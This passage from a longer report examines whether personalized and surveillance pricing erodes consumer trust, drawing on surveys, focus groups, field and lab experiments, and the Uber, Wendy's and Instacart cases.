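Only 2% found it acceptable to charge Apple users more. Consumer Reports' *Surveillance Pricing* (2026) cites a similar case, reported by the Wall Street Journal in 2012, in which the travel site Orbitz steered Mac users toward pricier hotels. Orbitz did this through the ranking of hotels rather than their prices.

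For decades, airlines have raised fares as flights fill up, yet the Dutch respondents disliked this almost as much as the airport burger prices. Long use doesn't make every practice seem fair. But the Dutch still fly, so a practice can stay unpopular for decades without driving buyers away.

Loyalty cards ranked highest, although they let a supermarket build a profile of each customer and tailor discounts to it. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest that Dutch shoppers may see nothing special in the cards because so many people have one. They also tried to explain the ranking by whether supply was scarce, the customer could see how the price worked, or the customer had alternatives, but each explanation had exceptions. Discounts ranked higher than surcharges on average. The answers don't fit dual entitlement neatly either, since the supermarket in the expensive street was only covering a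 cost. In Canada, 62% had accepted a higher rent for an apartment building whose foundation had cost more.

Richer and better-educated respondents were more accepting, although richer people are more likely to be charged high prices. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius warn against concluding that these respondents put principle above self-interest, because richer people may care less about prices.

### American polls from 2024 to 2026

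In May 2024 Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products and campaigns for consumer protection, asked 2,022 US adults about personalized pricing. Of these, 47% strongly opposed it, 19% somewhat opposed it, 26% were neither for nor against it, and 7% were in favor.

Consumer Reports' *American Experiences Survey* (2026) asked 2,183 adults from a nationally representative panel more specific questions about ride-hailing that April. 52% found it acceptable to base riders' discounts on their habits, such as how often they use the service, but only 9% accepted the use of other personal data such as gender, household income or type of phone. On surge pricing, 41% wanted companies to be required to keep prices consistent regardless of demand. Slightly fewer, 38%, would allow increases, with 32% favoring a fixed limit and 6% no limit. The other 21% were unsure.

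Ipsos' *People are not fans of dynamic pricing*, from around January 2026, found a similar difference. Six in ten Americans thought prices should be the same whenever someone buys, but 78% thought every buyer should pay the same. Six in ten also called dynamic pricing "gouging". Ipsos used the term for prices that differ between people as well as over time, so we can't tell from that last figure which kind of difference bothered them.

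In December 2025 Talker Research, a polling company, surveyed 2,000 Americans online. 66% said they would stop shopping at a retailer if they discovered it had charged them more than someone else because of their personal data or purchase history, 17% would keep shopping there, and 17% didn't know. Only 37% called personalized pricing less fair than fixed pricing, while 30% called it more fair and 33% saw no difference. These answers can be consistent, because the first question asked people to imagine paying more than someone else, while the second left them free to expect the lower price.

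Advocacy groups report the highest figures. *Strong Majority of Americans Want Corporations to End Deceptive Surveillance Pricing Schemes* (2026) reports a May 2026 poll for Groundwork Collaborative in which 76% favored efforts to end surveillance pricing, and 72% said they would accept smaller discounts on average if everyone got the same price. In Senate testimony that August, Hepner (2026) cited a poll by the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against the practice, showing about 78% support for new laws among Republicans, Democrats and independents. The testimony's footnote refers to a poll of Colorado voters.

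These figures are about ten points above the 66% who opposed personalized pricing in Consumer Reports' 2024 poll. The questions differ, and a quarter of the 2024 respondents were neutral. Some of the gap may come from wording. Companies and the FTC's leadership prefer "personalized pricing", according to the Consumer Federation of America (2026). The word "surveillance" invites disapproval before anyone has explained the practice.

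### People who had never heard of it

The polling firm Lake Research Partners ran three online focus groups for the American Economic Liberties Project in April 2026, with participants from battleground congressional districts. *Key Findings from Focus Groups on Surveillance Pricing* (2026) reports that virtually no participants knew beforehand that companies could use personal data to set individual prices. Some knew about dynamic pricing from airlines, hotels and ride apps, and many at first confused personalized pricing with inflation.

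After a brief explanation, participants called the practice manipulative and discriminatory. "I think the price should be the price," one said. Being watched upset them more consistently than being charged more, and they objected most strongly to the two together. The idea of personalized prices for medicine horrified them. A few thought they could benefit by hunting for deals, though some of them later decided the practice would still be unfair to others.

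Most also assumed that companies were already doing this to them. They found this easy to believe because many suspected that their phones were listening to them, and many of the older participants had seen their spouses get different prices for flights or hotels.

The memo was partly meant to find campaign language. It advises campaigners to tell people that personalized pricing is "already happening to you", and it describes low public awareness as a chance to define the practice. The sponsor, the American Economic Liberties Project, then announced in a press release, *Economic Liberties Unveils New Focus Group Research* (2026), that Americans "overwhelmingly oppose" the practice once they understand it. Three focus groups can't establish that, but they do suggest that many people have no settled opinion about personalized pricing and will form one from the first description they hear,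 which could come from a campaigner, a journalist or a shop offering a coupon.

### Trust over time

A survey that repeated the same question for years might show whether AI pricing is eroding trust, but the closest example is about AI in general. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center found that 52% of 3,488 US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. The share had already reached 52% in 2023, the year before the FTC began its pricing study, so concern rose before personalized pricing drew much public attention and has been roughly level since.

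The pricing polls don't repeat a question about trust in retailers or online shops, so they can't show whether that trust has fallen or held steady. Consumer Reports' 66% and Groundwork's 76% come from different pollsters asking different questions, so the gap between them doesn't establish that opposition rose over those two years.

Even a clear decline in trust would be hard to blame on AI, because inflation alone could make people trust shops less. The focus-group participants were already angry about gas, groceries, housing and stagnant wages, and they treated surveillance pricing as one more grievance.

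Meanwhile people are using AI more. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that about half of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, a substantial rise since the summer of 2024, and about a quarter used them daily. In the same survey, 71% thought that AI would make their personal information less secure. At least a fifth of adults must therefore use a technology that they expect to compromise their data. (They may think it worth the risk, or think that their data will leak whether or not they use it.)

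Shoppers give similarly mixed answers. Retail Dive reported that 51% of respondents to a 2026 survey by The Harris Poll and the marketing company Quad preferred to shop with AI-powered tools to reduce the risk of a bad purchase. But 75% said they would lose trust in AI shopping if its results were sponsored, according to Athens CEO's *75% of Americans Say They Would Lose Trust in AI Shopping* (2026). 71% said that personalized online pricing made them want to shop in stores, "where everyone pays the same price". That phrase implies that stores don't personalize prices, so it pushed respondents toward agreeing.

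### Between saying and doing

In a Talker Research survey, 66% of respondents said they would leave a retailer if they found out it had overcharged them. This figure does not predict lost sales, because overcharged customers may not find out. If one in 20 did and two-thirds of those left, the retailer would lose about 3% of the customers it overcharged.

Threatening a boycott is also easier than carrying one out, because a respondent doesn't have to drive to another store, pay its prices or remember the resolution a month later. Surveys therefore usually overstate how many people will boycott, and experiments that record purchases are a better guide. The number of people who threaten to leave also depends heavily on the question. *Dynamic Pricing Frustrating Consumers*, a 2024 Harris Poll report on a survey with NerdWallet, found that only 22% would refuse to spend money at a business that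 uses dynamic pricing. Another 25% would buy there "only when prices are down", which is bargain hunting rather than a boycott.

In a 2026 poll for the United Food and Commercial Workers union, 58% of Americans said that digital price tags would make them less likely to shop in a store, Gizmodo reported. Walmart aims to have such tags in every US store by the end of 2026, which would test on a large scale whether shoppers do as they say. Walmart says it won't use the tags to push up prices, and it presumably doesn't expect to lose many customers.

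People can also distrust a market while trusting their own seller. Kahneman and colleagues described a mechanic who finds that a car doesn't need the expensive part its owner asked for, but who could earn much more by fitting it. About 60% of respondents expected the mechanic to fit it, and on average they thought that fewer than four mechanics in ten would save the customer money. But among other respondents, who were asked about their own garage, 88% believed it would treat a regular customer fairly. Polls that cover only businesses in general will miss this trust in particular sellers.

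People can also keep buying from a seller they don't trust. The communication scholars Nora Draper and Joseph Turow describe one form of this, which they call digital resignation, in which people want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. Draper and Turow argue that companies cultivate this feeling, for instance with privacy policies that few people can understand. Resignation doesn't show up in sales figures, so the evidence for it has to come from surveys and interviews.

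The focus groups sounded resigned at times. Nearly everyone wanted a ban, or at least a disclaimer and a way to opt out, but some of the older participants thought opting out was pointless because websites bury their terms in long documents. Participants doubted that government, companies or the courts would fix the problem. One had heard that flights are cheaper at two in the morning and planned to set an alarm, but found it "discouraging" to have to do that.

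Resigned customers can still support a ban. Kahneman and colleagues noted that views about fairness can matter a great deal once they shape law, which has begun to happen in the United States. According to Consumer Reports, state legislators introduced two bills related to surveillance pricing in 2024, 13 in 2025 and more than 40 in 2026, and Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey had enacted laws by July 2026. Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026) reported that in November the New York City Council moved to ban the practice.

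## Experiments with unfair and personalized prices

Several companies have let economists test on real customers whether people who resent a price later buy less. Other researchers have built small artificial markets in which people trade for real money.

### The catalog that annoyed its best customers

Managers often say they avoid changing prices because they don't want to antagonize customers. Anderson and Simester (2010), in *Price Stickiness and Customer Antagonism*, tested whether this fear is justified by looking for customers who buy less later because they resent a price.

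The two professors worked with a retailer that sold software, electronics, books and similar goods, mostly by mail. They printed two versions of a catalog, each listing 86 products and marking down the same 36. One version cut those prices by an average of 34% and the other by 62%. Each customer received one version at random. The experiment covered more than 50,000 customers and lasted 28 months. Some of them had already paid full price, so the catalog showed them what they could have saved by waiting.

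Roberto (2012) recounts in *how to anger your best customers* that, among customers who had paid full price, those who got the deep-discount catalog placed 14.8% fewer orders than those who got the other catalog. Time reported that 34% of the deep-discount group ordered nothing, against 27% of the other group. The share of customers who ordered was therefore about 10% lower (66% instead of 73%). If the additional people who ordered nothing would otherwise have ordered as much as everyone else, they account for about two-thirds of the missing orders.

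Anderson and Simester describe this as an apparent boycott. It was strongest among customers who had bought most recently and at the highest prices, and average revenue from them fell by more than $90. They also bought fewer of the retailer's other products. The boycott lasted all 28 months and cost the retailer about $155,000 in profit, or roughly $3 per customer in the experiment.

Anderson's explanation is that the people who pay full price are often the ones who like the company most. Apple launched an iPhone at $599 in 2007 and cut the price to $399 within months. This upset the fans who had bought one straight away.

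Time's reporter suggested that some shoppers take a discount as a sign that a product isn't very good, so a steep one might put them off even if they don't care what anybody else paid. Anderson and Simester say they ruled out alternative explanations, and they found the same pattern at a second firm that sold a different kind of product. The second result makes it unlikely that the first retailer's customers were just unusual, though it doesn't by itself show whether the cause was anger or doubts about quality. Both catalogs contained discounts, so the 14.8% measures the harm from cutting prices by 62% rather than 34%. The harm compared with no discount could be larger.

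The retailer was only holding a sale, which most shoppers like, and it hadn't used software to single anyone out. If a sale can drive away a company's best customers, a price rise aimed at them would presumably do more damage once they noticed it. *Does Demand Fall When Customers Perceive That Prices Are Unfair* (Anderson and Simester, 2008) describes an earlier field test closer to that case, in which a mail-order firm charged more for larger sizes of women's clothes. Customers who needed the larger sizes reacted badly to paying more than customers who wore small ones, apparently because they thought it unfair. The higher prices reduced the firm's gross profit by 6% to 8%.

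Varying prices can increase sales. In *Price Variation, Antagonism, and Firm Pricing Policies*, Courty and Pagliero used data from a firm that had tried several pricing schemes, some of which changed prices more in response to demand than others. At the same average price, customers bought more under the schemes with more variation. They conclude that antagonism "cannot be first order", meaning that it is too small to be the main effect. Shoppers can benefit from changing prices by buying when prices are low, and at this firm the benefit apparently outweighed any resentment. The catalog's loyal customers had no such opportunity because they had already bought.

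### Prices that only one customer saw

Much of the best evidence that personalized pricing raises profits comes from ZipRecruiter, a website where employers advertise jobs and look for candidates. In 2015 it charged its smaller clients, which typically had fewer than 50 employees, $99 a month. For *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2022) ran two experiments on new clients of this kind.

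In the first experiment, in September 2015, ZipRecruiter randomly showed 7,867 prospective clients one of ten monthly prices, from $19 to $399. Raising the price from $99 to $199 cut the share who signed up by only a quarter. Before seeing a price, each business described the job, its location, and the benefits it offered. The economists turned these answers into 133 variables and used machine learning to estimate how strongly different businesses would react to a higher price. They then predicted what various pricing policies would earn. An extra client costs ZipRecruiter almost nothing to serve, so its revenue is roughly its profit.

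| Policy | Monthly price | Share who sign up | Revenue per prospect | Clients' gain per prospect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single price | $327 | 12% | $39.01 | $95.22 |
| Personalized prices | $126 to $6,292 | 12% | $46.57 | $71.41 |
| Personalized, with a $499 cap | $126 to $499 | 13% | $42.21 | $93.28 |

Personalized prices raised ZipRecruiter's predicted profit by 19% over the best single price and lowered clients' total gain by 25%. Clients lost about $3 for every extra dollar the company earned. Unlike in the thermometer example, where the shop gained exactly what the parent lost, much of the value here disappeared, presumably because some businesses that would have signed up at $327 turned down a much higher quote.

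Even so, 63% of clients would have paid less than $327. Smaller businesses and those hiring part-time staff were the most likely to get a lower price, while businesses that offered generous benefits tended to get a higher one. But the majority gained only by comparison with $327, because every personalized price was above the $99 that ZipRecruiter had been charging.

About a quarter of the personalized prices were higher than $399, the highest price in the experiment, so the model's predictions for them were guesses. ZipRecruiter's managers weren't willing to charge more than $499, partly because they feared "negative goodwill" from customers. With that cap, profit still rose by 8%, nearly half of the increase without a cap, and clients' total gain fell by only 2%, less than a tenth of the drop without a cap.

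The second experiment tested the predictions on new prospects in October and November 2015. ZipRecruiter charged some of them $99, some $249, and the rest a personalized price of up to $499. It earned $22.57 per prospect at $99, $37.79 at $249, and $41.59 with personalized prices. Personalized prices brought in 10% more than the $249 price, and the same share of prospects, 15%, signed up. Chance alone would produce a revenue gap that large about 7% of the time, so this result is less certain than the finding that $249 earns more than $99. The economists estimated that clients' total gain was 11% lower with personalized prices than at $249.

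Earlier versions give different figures for the loss to clients. The 23% loss that Xie cites comes from Dubé and Misra's 2017 working paper, which also put the loss at 47% compared with the old $99 price. Chicago Booth's *Is a Fair Price the Same Price for All?* reported that customers' gain "declines slightly", which fits the published result with the $499 cap but not the result without it.

Dubé and Misra also estimated what would happen if a law barred sellers from using some of the data. They tried 62 combinations of the clients' answers, and pricing on any of them left clients worse off in total than the best single price would have. But clients sometimes lost more when ZipRecruiter had less data about them, so a rule that bans only some kinds of data could leave clients worse off than no rule.

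### Why the two results fit together

A catalog company lost its best customers because of a sale, while ZipRecruiter could charge clients prices that differed by hundreds of dollars for the same service and profit from it. The catalog company's customers knew what they had paid and could see the new price in print. Each ZipRecruiter client saw only one quote. The company didn't publish its prices, and Dubé and Misra expected that most clients would never learn that others paid something different.

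ZipRecruiter's prospects were also new, so they had no earlier price from the company that could make them resent the new one. Anderson and Simester's 2004 field experiments found that deep promotions affect new and established customers differently in the long run. Only 27% of the clients who signed up at $249 stayed for at least four months, compared with 38% of those who signed up at $99. That difference is an ordinary effect of a higher price and gives no reason to think that anyone felt cheated.

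Xie's model of pricing agents explains why short relationships matter. Overcharging a customer once earns a seller the same amount whether the customer buys monthly or yearly, but the seller risks twelve times as many later sales with the monthly customer. The model therefore predicts that the same profit-seeking seller will hold back with frequent customers, especially if they buy many kinds of product, and charge more to customers who are about to leave or who have already lost trust in the seller.

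Together, the two experiments allow a rough estimate of how many customers would have to discover personalized pricing before it stopped earning more than a single price. ZipRecruiter's personalized prices earned 10% more than charging everyone $249. If customers who found out cut their purchases by 14.8%, as the catalog's customers did, personalized pricing would earn more until about 60% of customers found out. If two-thirds of those who found out left for good, as people in the Talker Research poll said they would, the threshold would fall to about 14%. These thresholds are rough because the two companies have little in common.

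Dubé and Misra didn't study backlash against personalized prices, but they warn that it could make customers more sensitive to price in the long run. They say this is more likely in consumer goods, where shoppers may notice personalized prices more easily and accept them less.

### Getting used to a higher price

If customers get used to a price they dislike, resentment should hurt a seller's business less over time. Xu (2026) tested this in *Reference-Dependent Pricing* on more than 800 vending machines with digital menus. Some machines, chosen at random, kept their usual prices for three to six months, while others raised prices by 3% or 6%. Fewer people came to the machines with higher prices right after the increase, but customer numbers recovered over the following months.

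In the second stage, Xu periodically discounted the prices so that every machine charged the same. During the discounts, customers whose machine had been 10% more expensive brought in 1% to 3% more revenue than other customers. They seem to have taken the higher price as normal, so the discounted price looked like a better bargain. The difference faded as they got used to the discounts.

This is good evidence that people adjust to a higher price, and it supports Kahneman and colleagues' idea that reference prices are mostly a matter of habit. It is weaker evidence that people would get used to personalized pricing, because the increases were small and everyone at a given machine paid the same. Someone who learns that a colleague pays less for the same chocolate bar has a new reason to be annoyed each time they buy one.

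The vending machine results suggest another reason the catalog customers might have bought less. People who get a 62% discount come to expect low prices, so they may balk at the full price later without feeling angry. This expectation alone doesn't easily explain why so many stopped ordering altogether, but it could have added to the effect.

A company that runs a short price test can miss a long boycott or mistake a temporary drop in sales for a permanent one. In Xu's simulations, a company that understood how customers form price expectations earned about 28% more profit than one that relied on a standard A/B test.

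### Turning down a good deal

In a laboratory, researchers can control what each customer knows about other people's prices. In Leibbrandt's *Behavioral reactions to price discrimination* (2020), customers were less likely to buy when their price was higher than another customer's and more likely to buy when it was lower, whether the price was above or below what the product was worth to them. Some customers therefore turned down purchases that would have left them better off, which buyers in most of the economic models never do.

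People were also more likely to buy at a price lower than someone else's, even when that price was more than they had been willing to pay. A seller could presumably exploit this by showing shoppers a higher price that another customer supposedly paid.

In Leibbrandt's experiment, sellers tended to avoid charging people different prices when prices were public. This protected customers who would have paid a markup, but sellers were also more likely to set prices too high for the customers who valued the product least and needed a discount.

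*Consumer Behavior under Benevolent Price Discrimination* (Erlei, Brenig and Engelbrecht, 2024) reports six online studies, with 3,951 participants in total, on how people react to a discount for poorer customers that doesn't raise anyone else's price. In the main design, better-off customers received 100 coins each round and poorer customers received 50. Two stores sold the same product, worth 150 coins to any buyer, for 100 coins, so poorer customers couldn't afford it. After two rounds, one store cut its price to 50 coins, but only for poorer customers.

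Better-off customers, who did not get the discount, could stay with the store or pay 10 coins to switch to another that sold the same product at the same price. Between 30% and 40% paid to switch. They were as likely to switch when luck had made them better off as when they had earned it, and many said they felt unfairly passed over for the discount. In a later study, where purchases affected whether the store could keep offering the discount, about twice as many people supported the store, but more people still avoided it than supported it.

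Protesting cost customers only three cents, but that was a fifth of what they gained from the purchase.

 Customers evidently resent some unequal prices that harm no one, so a boycott is a poor guide to whether a seller has exploited anybody.

### Buyers who hold back

Some people respond to personalized pricing by trying to get a lower price. Porat (2024), in *Bargaining with Algorithms*, gave participants $10 and offered to sell them a $10 Walmart gift card in each of up to four rounds. The first price was $7. The algorithm raised the next round's price by $1 if the participant bought the card and lowered it by $1 if they declined.

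Someone who values the card at $10 and buys it in all four rounds pays $7, $8, $9 and $10, and gains $6 in total. Someone who skips the first round pays $6, $7 and $8 in the others and gains $9. (Only one round, picked at random, could count for real money, and only for one participant in ten, but that doesn't change which strategy is best.)

Some participants worked this out and declined cards they would otherwise have bought. There was also some evidence that they turned down cards priced below what they had said the cards were worth to them. Both effects were stronger when Porat told participants that their purchases could change later prices.

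Other participants could stop the algorithm from recording a decision or delete the record afterwards, and either choice left the price unchanged. They tended to hide their purchases and leave their refusals on record. A person who skipped the first round and then hid three purchases at $6 would gain $12, twice as much as someone who bought every time. Legislators wrote such data rights to protect privacy, but buyers can also use them to get lower prices.

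Buyers do worse when they can't tell which data matter. Bó, Chen and Hakimov (2024), in *Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy*, sold Americans a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of winning £5. A statistical model set each person's price from their answers to a survey, and participants knew this. One group answered questions about financial risk, which plainly bear on how much someone would pay for a lottery ticket. The other group rated film genres, which bear on it less obviously. (People who like horror films, for example, tend to seek thrills.)

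The first group's answers differed from those of people who had no reason to lie on seven of ten questions, and the second group's differed on two. Only the first group got lower prices as a result. Participants could also pay to hide their answers and get a standard price. Fewer people in the film group did so, and some of those who didn't would have saved money by paying. Bó and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hagenbach and Salas in which people got worse at hiding revealing answers after researchers explained how the algorithm worked.

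Shoppers who give false answers or wait for a lower price may not resent the seller, but the refused gift cards were still lost sales. Some of these sales were only delayed, since participants declined one card to buy the next for less. Buyers may also end up with the wrong product. In another experiment that Bó and colleagues describe, Hillenbrand and Hippel found that people who knew their searches could raise the price sometimes accepted a product that suited them less.

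Phys.org's *The unintended consequences of tinkering with online prices* (2019) describes signs of similar behavior in real online shops. Some customers put more items in their carts in the hope of a special offer, or became choosier about what they bought. But retailers also got more page views and a better chance of a sale within the month. The shoppers were "becoming bargain hunters", which takes up their time but keeps them in the market.

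### Labels and blame

In a laboratory experiment in Ireland and Chile, the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, tested whether a notice helps shoppers recognize personalized prices. Its report, *The effects of online disclosure about personalised pricing on consumers* (2021), found that notices did little to help participants identify or understand personalized pricing, and could not confirm any significant effect on what they bought. In a questionnaire, the same participants on average called personalized pricing unfair and thought it should be prohibited.

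The result failed to confirm an effect but doesn't rule out a small one. It is consistent with the gap between what people say and what they do, and it should lower expectations for notices like the one New York now requires. Porat's participants reacted more strongly to disclosure, probably because they could use what it told them, which was that buying now could mean paying more later. A notice that only mentions personal data gives shoppers nothing to compare and no obvious way to respond.

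Whether a person or an algorithm sets a price can also affect how fair it seems. University of Colorado Boulder's *Consumers are more tolerant when algorithms drive price discrimination* describes a study by Nofar Duani, Alix Barasch and Vicki Morwitz. They asked more than 350 people to imagine shopping for insurance and learning that the insurer's prices depended on customers' age, gender and socioeconomic status. Some read that a sales manager set the prices, and others that an algorithm did. People in the algorithm group thought the pricing was fairer and said they would be more likely to buy. Barasch attributes this to people seeing an algorithm's decision as "just math, not personal".

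The researchers didn't find this tolerance for prices that change with time or demand, such as surge pricing, or for algorithms that charge disadvantaged people less. Erlei and colleagues did find a hint of it in that last case, which they call moderate evidence. When a manager chose to offer the discount for poorer customers, 37% of the better-off paid to leave the store, compared with 30% when managers had no part in the decision. The store lost many sales in both versions.

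The insurance study recorded only what people imagined they would do, and blaming the algorithm doesn't always calm real customers. In 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple's credit card had offered him 20 times the credit limit it offered his wife. He said a customer service representative told them, "it's just the algorithm". Other users made similar complaints, and the anger spread, although New York's financial regulator later found that Apple's banking partner had not discriminated by sex.

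If people do blame software less than they blame managers, sellers could use AI to charge prices that customers would punish if a person had set them. Customers might also come to resent algorithms in general, which would hurt honest sellers that use them.

### Where the lost customers went

A seller can clearly lose sales to resentment when customers can see that they paid more than they needed to, but it is much less clear that those customers buy less overall. Anderson and Simester counted orders from the retailer they worked with, so a customer who stopped ordering software there could have bought the same program from another shop. Erlei and colleagues gave dissatisfied customers a second store with the same product at the same price, and those who paid to switch went on buying. Xu's customers might have bought drinks elsewhere for a few weeks before they returned to the machine.

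A company running an experiment on its own customers can't usually see what they spend elsewhere. To detect people leaving a market, researchers would have to follow shoppers everywhere they spend money, for instance through bank or card records. They would also need some shoppers to have bad experiences with many sellers, because one bad seller gives people little reason to leave the market. No company can run that experiment alone, and few people would agree to take part.

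## Surge pricing and price tests in real markets

The ride-hailing company Uber has varied its prices for millions of customers for more than a decade and has reported its sales throughout. The burger chain Wendy's only talked about varying its prices, and Instacart ended its price tests after two weeks of bad publicity. These cases involve far more people than any experiment, but nobody can see what each company would have sold if it had left its prices alone.

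### Uber

Uber raises fares when more people in an area want rides than its drivers there can carry. For years the app showed the increase as a multiplier, so a $15 trip cost $30 when the multiplier was 2. The higher fare leads some people to wait or take the bus and gives drivers a reason to head for the busy area.

Suppose 80 people in one neighborhood want a ride at $15 on a rainy evening, and 50 cars are free. If the fare stays at $15, the first 50 people to ask get the cars. That group might include someone who would rather walk than pay $16 and leave out a nurse who is late for a shift and would pay $40. If 50 of the 80 would pay $22, a fare of $22 gets each of them a car, including the nurse. Riders who would have gotten a car at $15 pay $7 more.

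A fare that is too low can also waste drivers' time, because the app has to send cars from further away when none is free nearby. A driver who takes 15 minutes to reach each passenger and 15 minutes to deliver them carries two passengers an hour. With a 5-minute pickup, the same driver could carry three. The economists Juan Camilo Castillo, Dan Knoepfle and Glen Weyl call these long pickups wild goose chases.

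Surge pricing made many early Uber riders furious. In December 2014 a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney, and people trying to leave the area found Uber charging about four times its normal fares. Uber apologized and gave refunds. Its software had raised fares in response to a rush of requests, as it would on New Year's Eve, but riders saw the two occasions very differently. Earlier that year Uber had agreed with New York's attorney general to limit its fares during emergencies.

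Economists Peter Cohen, Robert Hahn and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion in 2016 using Uber's own data. The app calculated the surge precisely but rounded the multiplier before showing it, so two riders in almost identical conditions could see 1.2 and 1.3. Any difference in how often such riders booked had to come from the price. The economists used almost 50 million observations from four US cities to estimate that in 2015 riders got $1.60 of value beyond the fare for every dollar they spent on UberX, the company's standard service. This means that someone who paid $10 would, on average, have been willing to pay $26.

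The $1.60 measures what riders get from Uber as a whole, so it doesn't show that surge pricing is good for them. The data also cover only people who opened the app, and a rider who deleted it after a bad night wouldn't appear. (Two of the five economists worked for Uber.)

Castillo later compared surge pricing with a flat fare, using Uber's data from Houston and a model of how riders and drivers respond to prices. Surge pricing left riders better off by about 3.6% of total fares and drivers worse off by about 1%, and it slightly reduced Uber's own profit in the short run. Riders at every income level gained. By these estimates, Uber's surge pricing wasn't optimization against users, at least on average. Uber is therefore a poor test of whether exploitation drives customers away, though it can help show whether they leave over a practice that looks exploitative.

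Uber has since made its fares harder to judge by quoting one price for each trip, usually without a multiplier. Riders who saw "2x" knew that the fare was unusually high and could wait half an hour, but to judge a $27 quote they now have to remember what the same trip cost last week.

In 2025 Reuben Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford analyzed records of 1.5 million trips by 258 UK drivers. After Uber introduced a new pricing algorithm in 2023, the drivers earned less per hour after inflation, and Uber's typical share of the fare rose from about 25% to 29%. These findings are about drivers and don't show whether the algorithm tailored prices to individual riders.

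Uber's trips grew from 5.2 billion in 2018 to 11.3 billion in 2024. Both totals include food deliveries, and the company expanded into new places in the meantime, so the average rider may not have taken more rides. The growth does rule out a collapse in trust serious enough to sink the company, but Uber could still have lost many trips to resentment of surge pricing. Riders who resented it also had few alternatives, since Lyft, Uber's main American rival, raises its fares at busy times too.

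In *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools* (2026), Durbin and D'Innocenzio report that Americans have grown used to changing prices for flights, hotel rooms and rides but are much less comfortable with them for everyday purchases, as Wendy's learned in 2024.

### Wendy's

On February 15, 2024, Wendy's chief executive, Kirk Tanner, told investors that the company wanted to increase sales through upselling and dynamic pricing. It planned to spend about $20 million on digital menu boards for its company-run US restaurants. News outlets, including Fortune, then reported that Wendy's wanted to test menu prices that changed with demand during the day.

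Rogelberg (2024), in *Wendy's insists its trial with 'dynamic pricing' is all about prices going down*, describes the reaction to the company's plan to test dynamic pricing. A Bloomberg columnist called dynamic pricing for fast food exploitative, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called the plan "price gouging plain and simple". On February 27, Wendy's said that some reporters had misread the plan and that it did not intend to charge more when its restaurants were busiest. It said its new menu boards could help it offer discounts at slow times of day.

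A surcharge at busy times and a discount at quiet times can produce the same prices. A restaurant that sells a burger for $5 and adds $1 at noon charges the same as one that sells it for $6 and takes $1 off at other times. In the Canadian surveys of the 1980s, most people accepted a car dealer who stopped offering a discount but objected to one who added a surcharge of the same size. A company that wants its prices to follow demand therefore does better to set a high regular price and advertise discounts.

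Rogelberg also cites a 2016 study from the Wharton business school for the argument that high fares on a rainy night allow lower fares the rest of the time. The defense is weaker for burgers. A higher fare brings out more drivers, but a higher burger price at noon doesn't add kitchen capacity. It shortens the line by sending some customers away. The higher price could still pay for cheaper burgers at three o'clock, which would suit people who can choose when to eat.

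Wendy's gave up the idea of surge pricing before anyone had bought a burger at a surge price. Its customers judged the pricing unfair from news reports, which put them at a middle step in the chain from exploitation to reduced trade. Visits to Wendy's that spring would be weak evidence for or against an effect on trade, because customers had several other reasons to stay away. American fast-food prices had risen 5.8% in a year, and Wendy's, the most expensive of five big chains, had raised its own by 18.9% in 2022.

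Wendy's backed down 12 days after Tanner's call, before it had tried anything on customers. The retreat is still informative, because companies that back down this fast are responding to the threat of lost sales. But backing down also means that nobody measures how many sales they would have lost.

### Instacart

Instacart, which delivers groceries from other companies' stores, let some of those companies test prices on its app. In September 2025 Consumer Reports, Groundwork Collaborative and the media organization More Perfect Union asked 437 volunteers to shop on Instacart at the same moment, choosing the same items from the same stores. The app offered about three in four items at more than one price, and the highest price was up to 23% above the lowest. At one Safeway in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper.

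A single volunteer would have noticed nothing, because each one saw only an ordinary price for eggs.

Instacart said that it had assigned shoppers to groups at random. If so, these were A/B tests, and chance determined who got the higher price. They would not count as dynamic pricing, because prices differed between people at the same moment, or as personalized pricing, because prices didn't depend on data about anyone. The larger effect of such a test comes later, because a grocer that learns that people buy almost as many eggs at $4.79 as at $3.99 has a good reason to charge everyone $4.79.

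The three groups published their findings on December 9, 2025. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* describes the next two weeks. At least 12 members of Congress wrote to Instacart or the FTC, and Reuters reported that the FTC had opened an investigation. On December 22, Instacart ended the price tests, saying they had "missed the mark for some customers" and left people questioning the prices they saw.

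Instacart still lets grocers and food brands test promotions and discounts on its customers, and calls this standard practice in the industry. A grocer can therefore list the eggs at $4.79 and give half its shoppers 80 cents off, so that half pay $3.99 and half pay $4.79, as before.

### What happened to Instacart's orders

Instacart publishes its order totals every quarter, so anyone can check them for signs of a boycott. Growth in the table is relative to the same quarter a year earlier. Spending is the total value of what customers bought, including fees and tips.

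| Quarter | Orders (millions) | Growth in orders | Growth in spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 82.7 | 17% | 11% |
| July–September 2025 | 83.4 | 14% | 10% |
| October–December 2025 | 89.5 | 16% | 14% |
| January–March 2026 | 91.2 | 10% | 13% |
| April–June 2026 | 90.3 | 9% | 14% |
| July–September 2026 | 91.4 | 10% | 15% |

Order growth slowed from 16% when the story broke to 10% in the first full quarter afterwards, which at first sight looks like a boycott.

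But Instacart had told investors to expect slower order growth on its earnings call for the last quarter of 2025. Early in 2025 it had cut the minimum order for its paying members to $10, which brought in many small orders. By early 2026 the previous year's figures also included those small orders, so order growth had to slow. Instacart offered this explanation after the scandal and had an obvious interest in a harmless one, but the spending figures support it. Extra $10 orders add little to total spending, which grew about as fast after the exposure as before it, and faster than in the middle of 2025. According to Instacart (2026), customers spent $10,288 million from January to March, slightly above the top of its forecast range.

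Instacart's other figures are consistent with this. About 10 million customers placed at least one order in December 2025, a record, though some will have ordered before the story came out. In August the company said it had gained new customers over the past three quarters at its fastest rate since 2022.

A large, lasting boycott would be hard to miss in numbers like these, but a modest one would be easy to miss. Suppose a tenth of Instacart's customers heard about the tests and then ordered 14.8% less, as the catalog customers did after they saw the deep discounts. Orders would have fallen by about 1.5%, and growth in early 2026 would have been 10% instead of 11%, a difference outsiders couldn't distinguish from ordinary quarterly variation.

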